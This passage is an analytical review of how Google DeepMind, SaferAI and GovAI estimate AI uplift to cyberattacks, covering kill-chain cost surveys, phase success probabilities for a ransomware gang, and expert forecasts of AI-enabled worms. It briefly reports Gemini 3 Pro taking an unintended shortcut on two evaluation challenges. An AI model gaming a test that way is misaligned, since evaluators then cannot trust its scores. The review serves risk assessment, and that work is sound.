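The broader conclusion is that security tests pay too much attention to exploiting software flaws, while AI shows "significant potential" in neglected areas such as reconnaissance, evasion and persistence. (Evasion means avoiding detection, and persistence means keeping access over time.) The earlier version reports how the model did by skill:

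| Skill | Challenges solved | Numbers that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Operational security, including evasion | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Information gathering and reconnaissance | 11.11% | 1 of 9 |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6.25% | 1 of 16 |

The right-hand column is an inference, but it adds up to exactly 11 of 50, and the table of solved challenges does include six for evasion. All six are variants of two tasks, searching a large file system unnoticed and encrypting one unnoticed. In three of the six, the model had full information about how the detector worked. It succeeded in 44% and 50% of attempts at the two easiest variants, and in 5% to 10% of attempts at the other four. None of the solved challenges is described as a persistence task.

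So the case for evasion rests on one narrow group of tasks, most of which the model usually failed. The evidence for reconnaissance, where it solved one challenge in nine, points the other way. The researchers plausibly suggest that the model did better at evasion because those tasks needed fewer commands in a row, which left fewer chances for typing errors. If that is right, the ranking mostly reflects how an error-prone model handled long tasks, and a later model without such errors could produce a quite different ranking.

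The tests and the survey also use the phases differently. The earlier version sorts 32 sample challenges by kill chain phase and puts exploiting a public-facing application and using valid accounts under weaponization. In Lockheed Martin's model, weaponization comes before the attack reaches the victim, and ATT&CK lists both techniques under Initial Access. If the experts used the usual definition when they put weaponization at 36% of the cost, readers can infer little about that 36% from a model's score on these challenges.

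### A score that still needs its numbers

The fourth stage of the plan was to combine everything into a "cost differential score", a single number for how much a model could cheapen attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest weighting the results by how common or critical each attack type or phase is. They don't give a formula, but the inflation analogy implies one. As before, a phase takes a share *s* of an attack's cost, and AI makes it *k* times cheaper. If *w* is the weight of an attack type, then:

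remaining cost = sum over attack types of *w* × (sum over phases of *s*/*k*)

Subtracting the result from 1 gives the average saving. If a model would save attackers 20% on phishing, which has a weight of 0.7, and 40% on zero-day attacks, which have a weight of 0.3, the score is 26%. It would be 30% with equal weights. These numbers are invented because the researchers published no value for the score. They published solve rates and a colour-coded grid of attack types and phases that shows where AI might reduce costs. In the earlier version, the grid has six rows and seven columns, making 42 cells, which is more than the number of challenges the model failed.

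The survey could supply *s* and incident records could supply *w*, but *k* is missing. A solve rate can't take its place, because it doesn't measure time or money. A model that completes 40% of the tasks in a phase does about 40% of the work if the attacker can see at a glance which attempts worked, but it saves nothing if checking each attempt takes as long as doing the task. The plan calls for measuring how long a task takes with and without AI, how reliably the model succeeds, how much skill the user needs, and how easily the attack can be repeated against other targets. It doesn't explain how to turn those four measurements into one cost.

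A simpler way to estimate *k* would have been to ask the ten experts to repeat their phase-by-phase analysis of each attack, this time with a capable AI assistant available. Their answers would have been guesses, but in the right unit and from people who knew the work. They would also have included an interval, which neither the list of possibilities nor the grid has.

Google's public summary, *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, April 2025), presents the attack types, the bottlenecks and the 50 challenges but doesn't mention the survey. Its readers learned mainly about the tests, although the cost estimates were the most unusual part of the project.

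### What became of the scheme at Google

The scheme carried over into Google's decisions about new models. The company's Frontier Safety Framework, its set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, defines levels at which a model could contribute to severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists four versions of the framework, the latest from April 2026. A model reaches the cyber level, Cyber Uplift Level 1, if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause severe additional expected harm. A lower alert threshold is meant to give warning before a model reaches that level.

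For Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Google DeepMind again had experts estimate the cost of each kill chain phase, with one or two experts per attack. This time there was also an estimate of how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate, which provided a basis for the missing *k*. But the report's wording suggests that Google's own team made that estimate, not the outside specialists or the experts who estimated the costs. The report says the numbers informed the decision, but readers can't check how because it includes neither the costs nor the shares that could be automated.

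Google groups the same 50 challenges by four skills (reconnaissance, building tools, using tools, and staying hidden) instead of by the seven phases. This makes sense for testing, since a model that can write good software will use that ability in several phases. But it also makes the survey's results harder to apply, because nobody has published a cost share for "using tools".

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models and 1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of the improvement since Gemini 2.0 Flash may come from the test setup, because Gemini 3 Pro could also search the web and run Python. It found an unintended shortcut on two of the 11 challenges, though Google's experts judged that it could probably have solved them properly.

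Google made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if one attempt succeeded. This rule is sensible for testing whether a model can do something at all, but it is a poor guide to cost. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts, but an attacker facing a live network can't count on 199 failures going unnoticed.

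The result put Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold. To test whether it had also reached the critical level, Google used 13 new challenges that each simulate a whole attack, with several phases to complete in order. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. This is the most informative comparison in the report because it shows that a model can do nearly all of the separate tasks and still be far from completing a whole attack.

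Why the model failed is less clear. One explanation is that small chances multiply. If the model succeeded at each of four steps in 5% of attempts, every step would count as solved under Google's rule, but it would complete all four only once in 160,000 attempts. Another is that linking the steps is itself difficult, because an attacker has to remember what it found earlier and choose what to do next. The new challenges are also harder than the old ones. Success rates for each step would help to separate these explanations and to predict how the next model will perform. If small chances were the whole problem, a model that succeeded at each step 50% of the time would complete all four once in 16 attempts, instead of once in 160,000.

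Cybersecurity experts looked at the results and decided that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level. Google used the phases to choose its tests and to help interpret the results, but the decision was an overall judgment.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was also assessed as above the alert threshold and below the critical level, according to ConductAtlas, a site that analyses technology companies' documents. Other developers have adopted parts of the approach. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that companies often base their cyber threat models on kill chains, and recommends stating the assumptions behind them.

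By October 2026, Google was no longer confident that its newest model was below Cyber Uplift Level 1. The key finding of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, is that Google "cannot rule out" that the model would approach that level without safeguards. Google added safeguards in response.

thezvi also sees the big developers moving towards "holistic assessments", in which they run a variety of tests and then decide how things look overall. In thezvi's view, this works at a company that takes safety seriously and fails completely at one that only wants to appear to. Published cost estimates for each phase would give outsiders a way to tell the difference, since they could see which number Google's experts had changed between one model and the next. The 2025 survey is still the only time the company has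 shown them any.

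## Estimating the chance that each phase succeeds

Google's experts estimated the cost of each phase, whereas SaferAI estimated the chance that an attacker completes it. SaferAI published its baseline numbers for one scenario in full, with the reasoning behind them. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) prefer to estimate chances because a chance has one clear definition, while a cost combines time, money and knowledge that somebody has to convert into a common unit. They see the two measures as complementary, and their models include costs through the number of attacks a group can carry out.

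SaferAI began with a March 2025 pilot that linked scores on one benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) to one risk factor. By December it had nine complete risk models, from amateur invoice fraud to state espionage. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of them, a ransomware attack on a small firm. For the other eight, SaferAI used language models to simulate experts.

### One gang, one kind of firm

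The attackers are a gang of about ten people with resources of about $1 million. They are *affiliates*, meaning that they rent their ransomware from a larger criminal operator, which takes about 20% of each ransom. They look for firms with 75 to 250 employees that have not fixed a known flaw in a website or device connected to the internet. Once inside, they steal data and then encrypt the firm's files, so they can threaten to publish the data as well as withhold the key. The firm has reasonably good basic security.

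The model estimates how much damage such attacks cause in a year:

annual damage = number of gangs × attempts per gang × chance of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues model a world without useful AI in which 10 gangs each make 200 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 6.4% chance of success, and each success causes about $815,000 in damage, made up of $650,000 for recovery and an average ransom of $165,000. The ransom average includes the 70% of victims who pay nothing. Multiplying the number of gangs, attempts per gang, chance of success and damage per success gives about $104 million a year.

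Nobody has counted the gangs or their attempts, so the researchers estimated the number of gangs. They assumed there are 700 affiliates of all kinds, 200 of which are gangs of the right size. They then kept the 40% that attack firms like these, the 40% of those that both steal and encrypt data, and the 29% of those that get in through a software flaw. That leaves about nine gangs, which they rounded to ten. The share that both steal and encrypt is especially uncertain. The researchers chose 40% because it was the most directly usable figure, but other sources they cite report data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases. Some of those cases may involve theft without encryption, but using 83% would give about 19 gangs and nearly double the estimated annual damage.

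The researchers estimated the number of attempts in three ways. They got 150 a year from the gang's workload, 350 from records of past successes, and 400 from the number of ransoms a gang would need to stay motivated. They settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500. The estimates of 350 and 400 assume that about 10% of attempts succeed. With the model's own success rate of 6.4%, they would be about 550 and 625.

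The estimate of 350 attempts a year may also be ten times too high. It is based on one person succeeding three or four times a year, multiplied by ten to get the gang's total. But most of the sources count successes per affiliate, and elsewhere in the model an affiliate is the whole gang. If "affiliate" means the whole gang in the sources too, the estimate falls to about 35 attempts a year, which is below the range.

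### Which phases count

Murray and colleagues kept an ATT&CK tactic only if failing at it would defeat the whole attack, which left 11 of the 14 tactics ATT&CK had at the time. They dropped Persistence because a gang that finishes within a day may not need access that survives a restart. They dropped Credential Access because its main contribution, gaining powerful accounts, is already part of Privilege Escalation, and Defense Evasion because the chances of success for the other phases already account for it. Including a superfluous phase would count the same failure twice. If that phase had a 70% chance of success, it would wrongly remove 30% of the successful attacks from the estimate.

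If AI would help differently with the techniques within a tactic, the researchers can split the tactic into its techniques and combine their chances of success by one of three rules. Suppose one technique works 60% of the time and another 50%. Under AND, the attacker needs both to work, so the chance is 30%. Under OR, the attacker can try both and needs only one to work, so the chance is 60% + 50% − 30% = 80%. Under CHOICE, the attacker can try only one, perhaps because a failed attempt would alert the defender. The chance is 60% if the attacker picks the better technique and 55% if the attacker picks at random.

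The same two estimates can therefore give an overall chance anywhere from 30% to 80%, so choosing the wrong rule can distort the result more than a moderate error in either estimate. The figures for AND and OR assume that the techniques fail independently. If one watchful IT department tends to stop both, the chance under OR could be as low as 60%. In the ransomware scenario, the researchers split only the final tactic, Impact, into encrypting the files and getting the victim to pay.

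An older alternative is the attack tree, a diagram of the routes through a network to the attacker's goal. SaferAI rejected it because no single network can represent thousands of different firms, data on any particular setup are scarce, and a full tree would need more estimates than experts could provide. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe a more general trade-off. Narrow questions are easier to answer and to match to a test of AI, but a list of specific routes will miss some that an expert would have allowed for in answering a broader question. Experts may also picture different routes, and their combined answers may describe no possible attack. Asking about whole tactics is a compromise between one broad question and hundreds of narrow ones.

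### From 1,000 attempts to 64 successes

The model calculates the chance that the whole attack succeeds with the product rule:

chance of success = *P*(phase 1) × *P*(phase 2, given phase 1) × *P*(phase 3, given phase 2) × …

Each factor is the chance that an attacker who got through the previous phase also gets through the current one. The estimate only needs to condition on the previous phase because, in the model, an attacker can't reach a phase without passing all the earlier ones.

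An attempt begins when the gang attacks a device that it already knows to be vulnerable. Reconnaissance and Resource Development are complete by then, so they have a chance of 100%. The other nine phases have these baseline estimates:

| Phase | What the gang must do | Best guess | 5th to 95th percentile | Still going, of 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | Get in through the flaw | 60% | 25–90% | 600 |
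| Execution | Run its own code | 50% | 20–90% | 300 |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% | 210 |
| Discovery | Find the important systems | 85% | 70–95% | 179 |
| Lateral Movement | Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% | 116 |
| Collection | Gather valuable data | 90% | 75–95% | 104 |
| Command and Control | Keep a channel open | 90% | 80–100% | 94 |
| Exfiltration | Send the data out | 85% | 70–90% | 80 |
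| Impact | Encrypt the files | 80% | 60–90% | 64 |

Almost 94% of attempts fail at one of the nine phases, although no single phase looks very hard. Attackers succeed at even the hardest one half the time.

As a check, Murray and colleagues worked out what the gang would earn. About 13 successes a year would bring in $2.1 million in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs. If everyone in the business earned that much, ransoms worldwide would come to about $600 million a year, reasonably close to a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. This suggests that the product is plausible, but it can't confirm the separate numbers, because a gang that made 400 attempts with a 3.2% chance of success would earn the same.

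Overlooking the words "given phase 1" is easy and makes attacks look harder than they are. Suppose half of all firms are careless and half are careful, and attackers get through each of two phases 90% of the time at careless firms and 10% of the time at careful ones. The average chance is 50% for each phase, and multiplying the averages gives a 25% chance of passing both. The true chance is 41%, because attackers who pass the first phase are mostly inside careless firms, so they pass the second 82% of the time. SaferAI asks for the right quantity, but some of its evidence is general statistics, such as the share of companies that use a certain kind of security software. These statistics cover all firms, including those that would have kept the gang out, so the 6.4% may be too low.

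SaferAI had a specialist review each baseline, and it tested one reviewer by replacing three of twelve probabilities with false ones, each with a matching rationale. According to Murray and colleagues, the reviewer objected to all three. He suggested lowering a false 85% for Execution to 60%, much closer to the original 50%. He also rejected a false 25% for Collection, since he didn't expect that phase to be much of an obstacle. For Privilege Escalation, changed from 70% to 90%, he said only that the estimates felt "a little high", which is as consistent with 85% as with 70%. SaferAI had warned him that some values might be false, and the published log doesn't show how often he objected to the nine genuine ones. The test is good evidence that he read the numbers carefully, but much weaker evidence that the genuine numbers are right.

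### Partial success and repeated phases

In the model, an attacker either passes or fails each phase, but real attacks can partly succeed. Of the 80 attempts in the table that get data out, 16 then fail to encrypt the files. The model treats those 16 as complete failures that cause no damage, although the gang could still demand money for the data. Murray and colleagues call this a first-order approximation that keeps the number of estimates manageable, and they want future models to include degrees of success. Their defence is fair for a first attempt, but the omission could soon matter more because, as they note, a well-known ransomware group called Cl0p increasingly steals data without encrypting anything.

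Gangs may also have to repeat a phase, such as moving between machines, but the experts give a single chance for all the moves together. A combined chance of about 66% could describe a gang that makes three independent moves, each with an 87% chance of success, or a gang whose first move has a 66% chance and which can then reuse the same method without fail. An AI that helps only with the first move would raise the second gang's chance much more than the first's. The researchers chose the single question because it is simpler to ask, but they concede that it may be harder to answer well, since the expert has to imagine all the repetitions at once.

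Setting preparation's chance of success at 100% creates a similar burden. The model includes the quality of preparation in later phases, so experts estimating Execution have to remember that AI may already have helped the gang choose a weaker firm and improve its malware.

The models also assume that defences stay the same and that attackers have full access to the AI. Murray and colleagues justify these assumptions by arguing that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders do, and that determined users can still get around developers' safeguards.

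### Nine experts, fifty estimates each

To estimate what AI would change, SaferAI asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine agreed. They followed the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a modified Delphi method. Each expert first made estimates alone and wrote down their reasons. Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events, then led the group in an online discussion of the answers. The experts didn't have to agree or change their minds. Afterwards, each made a second set of estimates alone, and SaferAI combined those.

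For each estimate, experts gave four answers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they were that the true value lay between the lowest and highest. The confidence level makes the ranges comparable, because a range of 40% to 60% reflects far more doubt when the expert is 50% confident in it than when the expert is 95% confident.

The questions were about a hypothetical large language model (LLM), not an existing AI system. Murray and colleagues give their general form: "If an LLM could perform all tasks up to task X", how likely is a certain event when attackers use that LLM? "Up to task X" means that the model solves task X and everything easier more than nine times out of ten, and mostly fails at anything harder. The experts also had to infer what else such a model could do. For example, if task X was a difficult cryptography puzzle, they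 had to consider whether a model that could solve it would also be good at spreading through a company's network.

The tasks came from two benchmarks. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that people reported to companies for a reward. There were five tasks for each of ten risk factors, so each expert had to make 50 estimates per round. Each estimate required four numbers and a written reason, for a total of 400 numbers per expert over two rounds.

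The exercise cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks, which is shorter than the three to four months that *Scalable Delphi* (2026) gives for a typical three-round Delphi study. At the same rate, all nine scenarios would have cost about $90,000, which is very little for an AI developer. Finding people who know both fields and have the time was probably a bigger obstacle than the cost.

To save work, SaferAI didn't ask about phases with a baseline chance of success of 85% or more, which excluded Discovery, Collection, Command and Control, and Exfiltration. Each leaves little room for improvement, but only 58.5% of attackers get through all four. If AI made all four certain to succeed, the number of successful attacks would rise by a factor of 1.7, compared with 1.5 for perfecting Lateral Movement, which SaferAI did ask about. If the four stay at their baseline values, the overall chance of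 success can't exceed 58.5%, even if AI makes every other phase certain to succeed. Asking one question about the four phases together would have been better, and would have added only five estimates per expert.

### Closer on chances than on numbers

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, than about the chances of passing a phase. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable, while their disagreement about chances stayed at a similar level. Murray and colleagues point out that this may be partly because a chance can't exceed 100%, while the number of gangs has no such limit. A phase that starts at 80%, for example, can improve by a factor of at most 1.25.

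Disagreement about quantities has a large effect on the total. SaferAI's simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for each risk factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Suppose eight experts' answers imply damage of $100 million a year and the ninth's imply $5 billion. The average is then $644 million, more than six times the figure implied by eight of the nine experts' answers. The real results showed a similar pattern, with the average above the range that contained the middle half of the simulated outcomes. Reporting the median alongside the average gives readers a better idea of what most of the experts thought without hiding the possibility of very large losses.

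The researchers also tested whether experts were more uncertain when they disagreed with the others. For each expert, they correlated the width of the ranges with the distance of the best guesses from the group's average. A correlation near 1 means that the expert gave wider ranges when further from the group. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts were apparently just as sure when they disagreed with the group. The test can't establish whether this is overconfidence, because an expert who knows something the others don't has good reason to be sure of an unusual estimate. A better test would use questions with known answers, such as how often professional testers got through each phase in past exercises.

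Two odd answers also have more than one possible explanation. One expert gave the same estimate for every level of AI, which could reflect carelessness or a belief that AI doesn't affect that factor. Another gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, as if AI would make attackers much worse off. Murray and colleagues suspect that this expert overlooked the baseline, but the expert may have disagreed with it. If the question was about the number of gangs, for example, the answer would have been about three, which is within SaferAI's range of 1 to 40.

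This second possibility exposes a flaw in the design. SaferAI calculated uplift by comparing the experts' estimates with a baseline that wasn't their own. An expert who thinks there are 30 gangs today, and that AI will change nothing, would answer "30" and appear to predict a threefold increase. SaferAI could have avoided this by first asking each expert for a baseline and measuring uplift against that.

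### Reasons that came out in the workshop

The discussion between the two rounds may be more useful than the numbers, because the experts had to explain what they thought would stop a gang. On the question of how many gangs there are, some argued that the hardest barrier for a newcomer is persuading a ransomware operator to accept them, rather than anything technical. LockBit, once the largest operator, asked would-be affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others replied that new gangs could do without an operator by reusing old ransomware code that anyone can download. This drew the objection that victims take a threat more seriously when it comes from a name they know. A study that asked only about the phases of an attack would probably have missed this exchange.

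The discussion of attempts was similar. AI could greatly shorten the most time-consuming technical work, such as finding flaws and writing exploits. But the experts weren't sure that gangs would use the time saved to attack more firms, since more attacks could attract more attention. An expert who considers only speed will give a much higher estimate than one who considers the risk of arrest.

On Execution, the experts discussed whether AI would mostly help the weaker gangs, and whether this would matter much if those gangs carry out few of the attacks. The answer depends on whether the chance of success is averaged over gangs or over attempts. Suppose two strong gangs make 80% of all attempts and succeed 10% of the time, while eight weak gangs make the other 20% and succeed 2% of the time. If AI makes the weak gangs as good as the strong ones, the average over gangs rises from 3.6% to 10%,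 but the average over attempts rises only from 8.4% to 10%. SaferAI needs the average over attempts because it multiplies the chance by the number of attempts. An expert who averaged over gangs would predict nearly three times as many successes instead of about 1.2 times as many.

For Privilege Escalation, those who expected little uplift said that success depends mostly on how the firm has set up its systems. Those who expected more thought that most small firms' systems are set up so badly that a gang with a good AI would usually succeed. Experts' disagreement was among the widest on the probability of getting the victim to pay. Some doubted that an AI's skill at coding is good evidence of its skill at negotiating, especially now that developers train models so heavily on technical tasks. Others noted that many firms decide by company policy whether to pay, whatever the gang writes.

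Researchers could settle some of these disputes with evidence. Police records and leaked chat logs might show how operators choose their affiliates, or what share of attacks the busiest gangs carry out. If two experts had each estimated only the total annual damage, they might never have discovered that they disagreed on these points.

### Did the hardest phase really change?

SaferAI found that AI changes which attack phase is the bottleneck. Measured by share of surprisal, Privilege Escalation is a bigger obstacle than Lateral Movement for a gang without AI. For a gang with the best AI of late 2025, Lateral Movement is the bigger obstacle, because the experts expected that AI to help considerably with Privilege Escalation but very little with Lateral Movement.

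A small improvement in one phase was enough to reverse the order because the two phases were almost level in the baseline table. Lateral Movement has the lower best guess there, 65% against 70% for Privilege Escalation. Privilege Escalation probably ranks as harder because its range extends much further down, to 25%, which lowers its average. A distribution that fits its range has an average of about 60%, against about 65% for Lateral Movement.

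The benchmarks may also have contributed. The experts estimated Privilege Escalation from BountyBench tasks, which involve realistic flaws, and Lateral Movement from Cybench puzzles. Murray and colleagues say neither benchmark suits Lateral Movement well. Across all the factors, estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench than with Cybench. Perhaps the experts saw AI as less useful for moving through a network only because SaferAI had asked them to imagine an AI that was good at puzzles. Swapping the benchmarks for half the experts would have tested this.

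More recent evidence suggests that attackers do find AI useful for this phase. In 2026 Anthropic reported that, among the people it found using AI for cyber operations, the share it rated medium risk or higher had risen from 33% to 56% in under a year. The growth was concentrated among people using AI for especially harmful activities, including lateral movement. These figures measure how attackers use AI, not how often they succeed.

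### Beyond the end of the scale

Both benchmarks still left room for higher scores when SaferAI chose them. GPT-4o had solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, and by autumn 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the tasks that Anthropic ran. On BountyBench, the best result SaferAI could find for detecting flaws was 12.5%. Models in late 2026 score far higher on both benchmarks.

The level that SaferAI labelled "state of the art" was modest even then. In the human experts' version, the hardest Cybench puzzle that an AI at this level could reliably solve had taken the fastest human team 11 minutes. On BountyBench, the label was based on a task that Murray and colleagues rank 13th in one place and 16th in another. Their procedure set the limit at 14th, so if the task ranks 16th, they should have used a much easier one.

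SaferAI allowed for progress in AI by asking experts about five levels of task difficulty. A user with a newer AI can skip the 2025 level and use the estimate for an AI that solves every task in both benchmarks, which is the top of the scale. Successive generations of AI that reach the top get the same estimate, even if one only just solves the hardest task and the next solves it easily. Extending the scale would require harder tasks and another round of expert estimates.

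Outsiders can check a prediction made for the top of the scale. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues say that one of their ransomware models implies a substantial rise in attacks per gang once AI solves all of BountyBench. They expect the rise to be large enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice.

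## A single missing capability: the study of AI-enabled worms

SaferAI's experts answered questions about many phases of one attack, whereas Halstead and Righetti, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), focused their study on a single obstacle. They asked how much more damage computer worms would do if AI gave moderately skilled hackers a capability that almost none of them have.

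Because a worm spreads by itself, the attacker doesn't have to break into each machine separately. The study covers only *data-damaging worms*, which wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on a large number of machines. The missing capability is developing what Halstead and Righetti call an *elite exploit*. Such an exploit works without the victim doing anything, such as opening an email. It lets the attacker run code remotely with at least an administrator's rights, and it works against more than 10 million systems. Developing one includes finding the software flaw as well as writing the code that exploits it.

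Halstead and Righetti chose worms partly because this obstacle is narrow. They argue that espionage and attacks on power grids require a much broader set of skills, which makes them less suited to a study of one capability.

### One leak and two worms

By 2012, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had EternalBlue, an elite exploit against a file-sharing feature of Windows. It used the exploit for spying for at least five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole EternalBlue and published it on 14 April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many users hadn't installed it.

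WannaCry, a North Korean worm that used EternalBlue, appeared 28 days after the leak. It encrypted files on about 230,000 machines in roughly seven hours, before a researcher found a way to switch it off. NotPetya, a Russian worm aimed at Ukraine, followed 74 days after the leak and hit about 670,000 machines. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused $1 billion to $4 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion.

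Before 2005, hackers working alone released many worms. Then email filters and automatic updates made worms much harder to spread. On a list of 17 major worms released between 1998 and 2023, only WannaCry and NotPetya came after 2008. After eight years with no worms on the list, an exploit leaked, and these two destructive worms appeared within eleven weeks. This timing suggests that attackers had lacked the exploit, but both worms followed the same leak, so they amount to only one case.

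The best evidence in that case is an early version of WannaCry that security researchers found in February 2017, two months before the leak. That version had no means of spreading. North Korea apparently had the ransomware already, and the leaked exploit gave the ransomware a way to spread.

A single missing capability explains NotPetya, the more expensive of the two worms, less well. The exploit helped, but the worm also depended on a second break-in, a second way of spreading and Russia's war with Ukraine. Its makers started work in December 2016 and may have had the NSA's tools by February. They got into Ukrainian companies by tampering with accounting software that 80% of the country's firms used, and the worm could also infect fully updated machines by using stolen passwords. The war gave Russia a motive that most states lack.

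Halstead and Righetti also consider whether the leak made attackers more willing to use an elite exploit, rather than giving them one they couldn't have made. A state would normally save its own elite exploit for espionage, because a worm reveals the flaw and prompts everyone to fix it. Once EternalBlue was public, a state lost nothing by using it. Halstead and Righetti think Russia could probably develop elite exploits in 2017 and are less sure about North Korea. If the two worms were released because there was no longer a secret to protect, they are very little evidence of what less skilled attackers could do with an elite exploit.

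The leak tested those attackers, since it gave everyone the exploit for free. The survey's respondents estimated that there were about a million hobbyists and 10,000 to 100,000 individual professionals, yet none of these attackers released a major destructive worm. Someone of unknown skill released EternalRocks, which combined seven of the leaked tools, compared with WannaCry's two. It had no destructive payload, and its developer shut it down after press attention. Halstead and Righetti take EternalRocks as weak evidence that the exploit was the main obstacle. They also concede that the rest of the work can't be trivial, since even WannaCry's state-backed makers left many errors in its code. Individuals had only about three months to build something before most machines had the fix, so their failure doesn't show that they would fail with a year and a new exploit.

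Estimates of the work involved are just as inconclusive. The NSA reportedly took nearly a year to develop EternalBlue, which is about 12 to 60 person-months if one to five people worked on it. Halstead and Righetti's guesses for the rest of WannaCry range from 3 to 25 person-months. The ranges overlap, so their hypothesis that the exploit is much harder than everything else combined is plausible but far from proven.

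An elite exploit is also not enough. Halstead and Righetti used an AI model to search a public list of flaws that attackers had exploited before the makers knew of them. It found about nine elite exploits from 2020 to 2025, all used by states or customers of spyware companies. Microsoft considered one, a 2021 attack on its Exchange email servers, suitable for a worm. A Chinese state group used it against tens of thousands of organisations, but no major destructive worm followed.

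### Capability, willingness and damage

The model therefore includes willingness as well as capability. It divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most powerful states. For each class, *capability* is the chance that its members can build a data-damaging worm within a year, and *willingness* is the chance that at least one member would release it. Multiplying them gives *p*, the chance of an attack from that class. The model then combines the five classes:

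chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅)

expected damage = chance of at least one attack × damage from an attack

The model stops at the first major worm of the year, because that worm might frighten defenders into improving their security or inspire imitators. Halstead and Righetti set the damage estimate themselves, at $1 billion to $150 billion, and surveyed others about capability and willingness.

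The researchers invited 33 people. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 cybersecurity experts replied, though only 6 of the experts completed the full survey. In a second round that winter, 13 superforecasters and 4 experts replied. The experts were people the researchers could easily reach, and some had also commented on drafts of the study. Respondents never discussed their answers with each other, so this was not a Delphi study. The table gives the second-round medians, with the experts' first and the superforecasters' second.

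| Class of attacker | Can develop an elite exploit | Can do the rest of the work | At least one would release the worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1% | 90% / 99% |
| Individual professional | 0% / 0.5% | 0% / 7% | 85% / 99% |
| Team of 10 professionals | 1% / 25% | 5% / 50% | 60% / 90% |
| State-level team of 100 | 27% / 70% | 55% / 95% | 57% / 18% |
| State-level team of 1,000 | 94% / 95% | 98% / 99% | 35% / 5% |

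In every class, respondents thought the exploit was at least as hard as the rest of the work. They had all read a 16-page version of the study beforehand, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Where the evidence was unclear, Halstead and Righetti also moved their own capability estimates towards the survey's, so their agreement with the respondents isn't independent either.

Putting these medians through the formula gives a yearly chance of a worm of about 38% for the experts and 26% for the superforecasters. Halstead and Righetti's own medians give about 4%. Their published results differ somewhat because they come from simulations that use the full ranges. The two survey groups' figures are fairly close, but they reflect different threats. The experts' figure comes mostly from the strongest states and the superforecasters' mostly from criminal teams and middling states, so the two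 views would call for very different precautions.

The treatment of individuals is a more serious problem. Halstead and Righetti assume that all members of a class are equally capable, so a 7% chance means a 7% chance that all individual professionals can do the rest of the work and a 93% chance that none can. If it instead meant that 7% of them can, 700 out of 10,000 people could do it, and a single willing one would be enough. The two readings lead to very different forecasts for this class. Halstead and Righetti say in a footnote that separately estimating the number of attackers in each class might have been better.

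### The condition and the answers

Respondents had to imagine that a study at the end of 2025 found that the best AI models enable 25% of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, to develop elite exploits in three months of full-time effort. They also had to assume that the models had no safeguards and that anyone could download them. "Moderately skilled" refers to the individual professionals in the table.

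This condition is much clearer than SaferAI's because it specifies who gains the ability, what they can do and how long it takes them. SaferAI's condition described an AI by the hardest benchmark task it could solve, so experts had to work out what that meant for a criminal.

In the first round, respondents estimated the overall risk for 2026 with and without the condition. These are the median answers:

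| Estimate for 2026 | Experts, before | Experts, after | Superforecasters, before | Superforecasters, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage | about 12% | 41% | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms | $15 billion | $67 billion | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The chance of a $10 billion worm roughly tripled, and Halstead and Righetti describe expected damage as rising two- to fivefold. Their risk model, which counts only the first major worm, implies an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

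The change in the chance is more trustworthy than the change in expected damage, because expected damage depends heavily on extreme cases that nobody can estimate well. Even without the condition, the median expert gave a 0.095% chance that worms would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in damage in 2026, which alone adds about $1 billion to $9.5 billion to expected damage. Halstead and Righetti themselves find the "before" figures of $10 billion and $15 billion implausible, because data-damaging worms have cost only about $1 billion a year on average since 2009.

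They interpret the increases as a sign that respondents see elite exploits as a key bottleneck, but the tripling may instead measure the effect of a very capable AI in general. The median expert in the second round gave individual professionals a 0% chance of doing the rest of the work, so if AI helped them only with the exploit, their chance of building a worm would still be zero. Experts who expected a large increase must therefore have disagreed with that median or assumed that AI would help with other things too. Some respondents did say that such an AI would also make criminal teams and states more capable, and Halstead and Righetti expect a model that is good at writing exploits to be good at writing worms.

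A second condition could have separated the two. Respondents could have imagined another leak like the one in 2017, in which everyone gets a new elite exploit but AI doesn't improve. If their estimates tripled in that case too, the lack of such an exploit would be what holds attackers back.

### Worms that don't need an elite exploit

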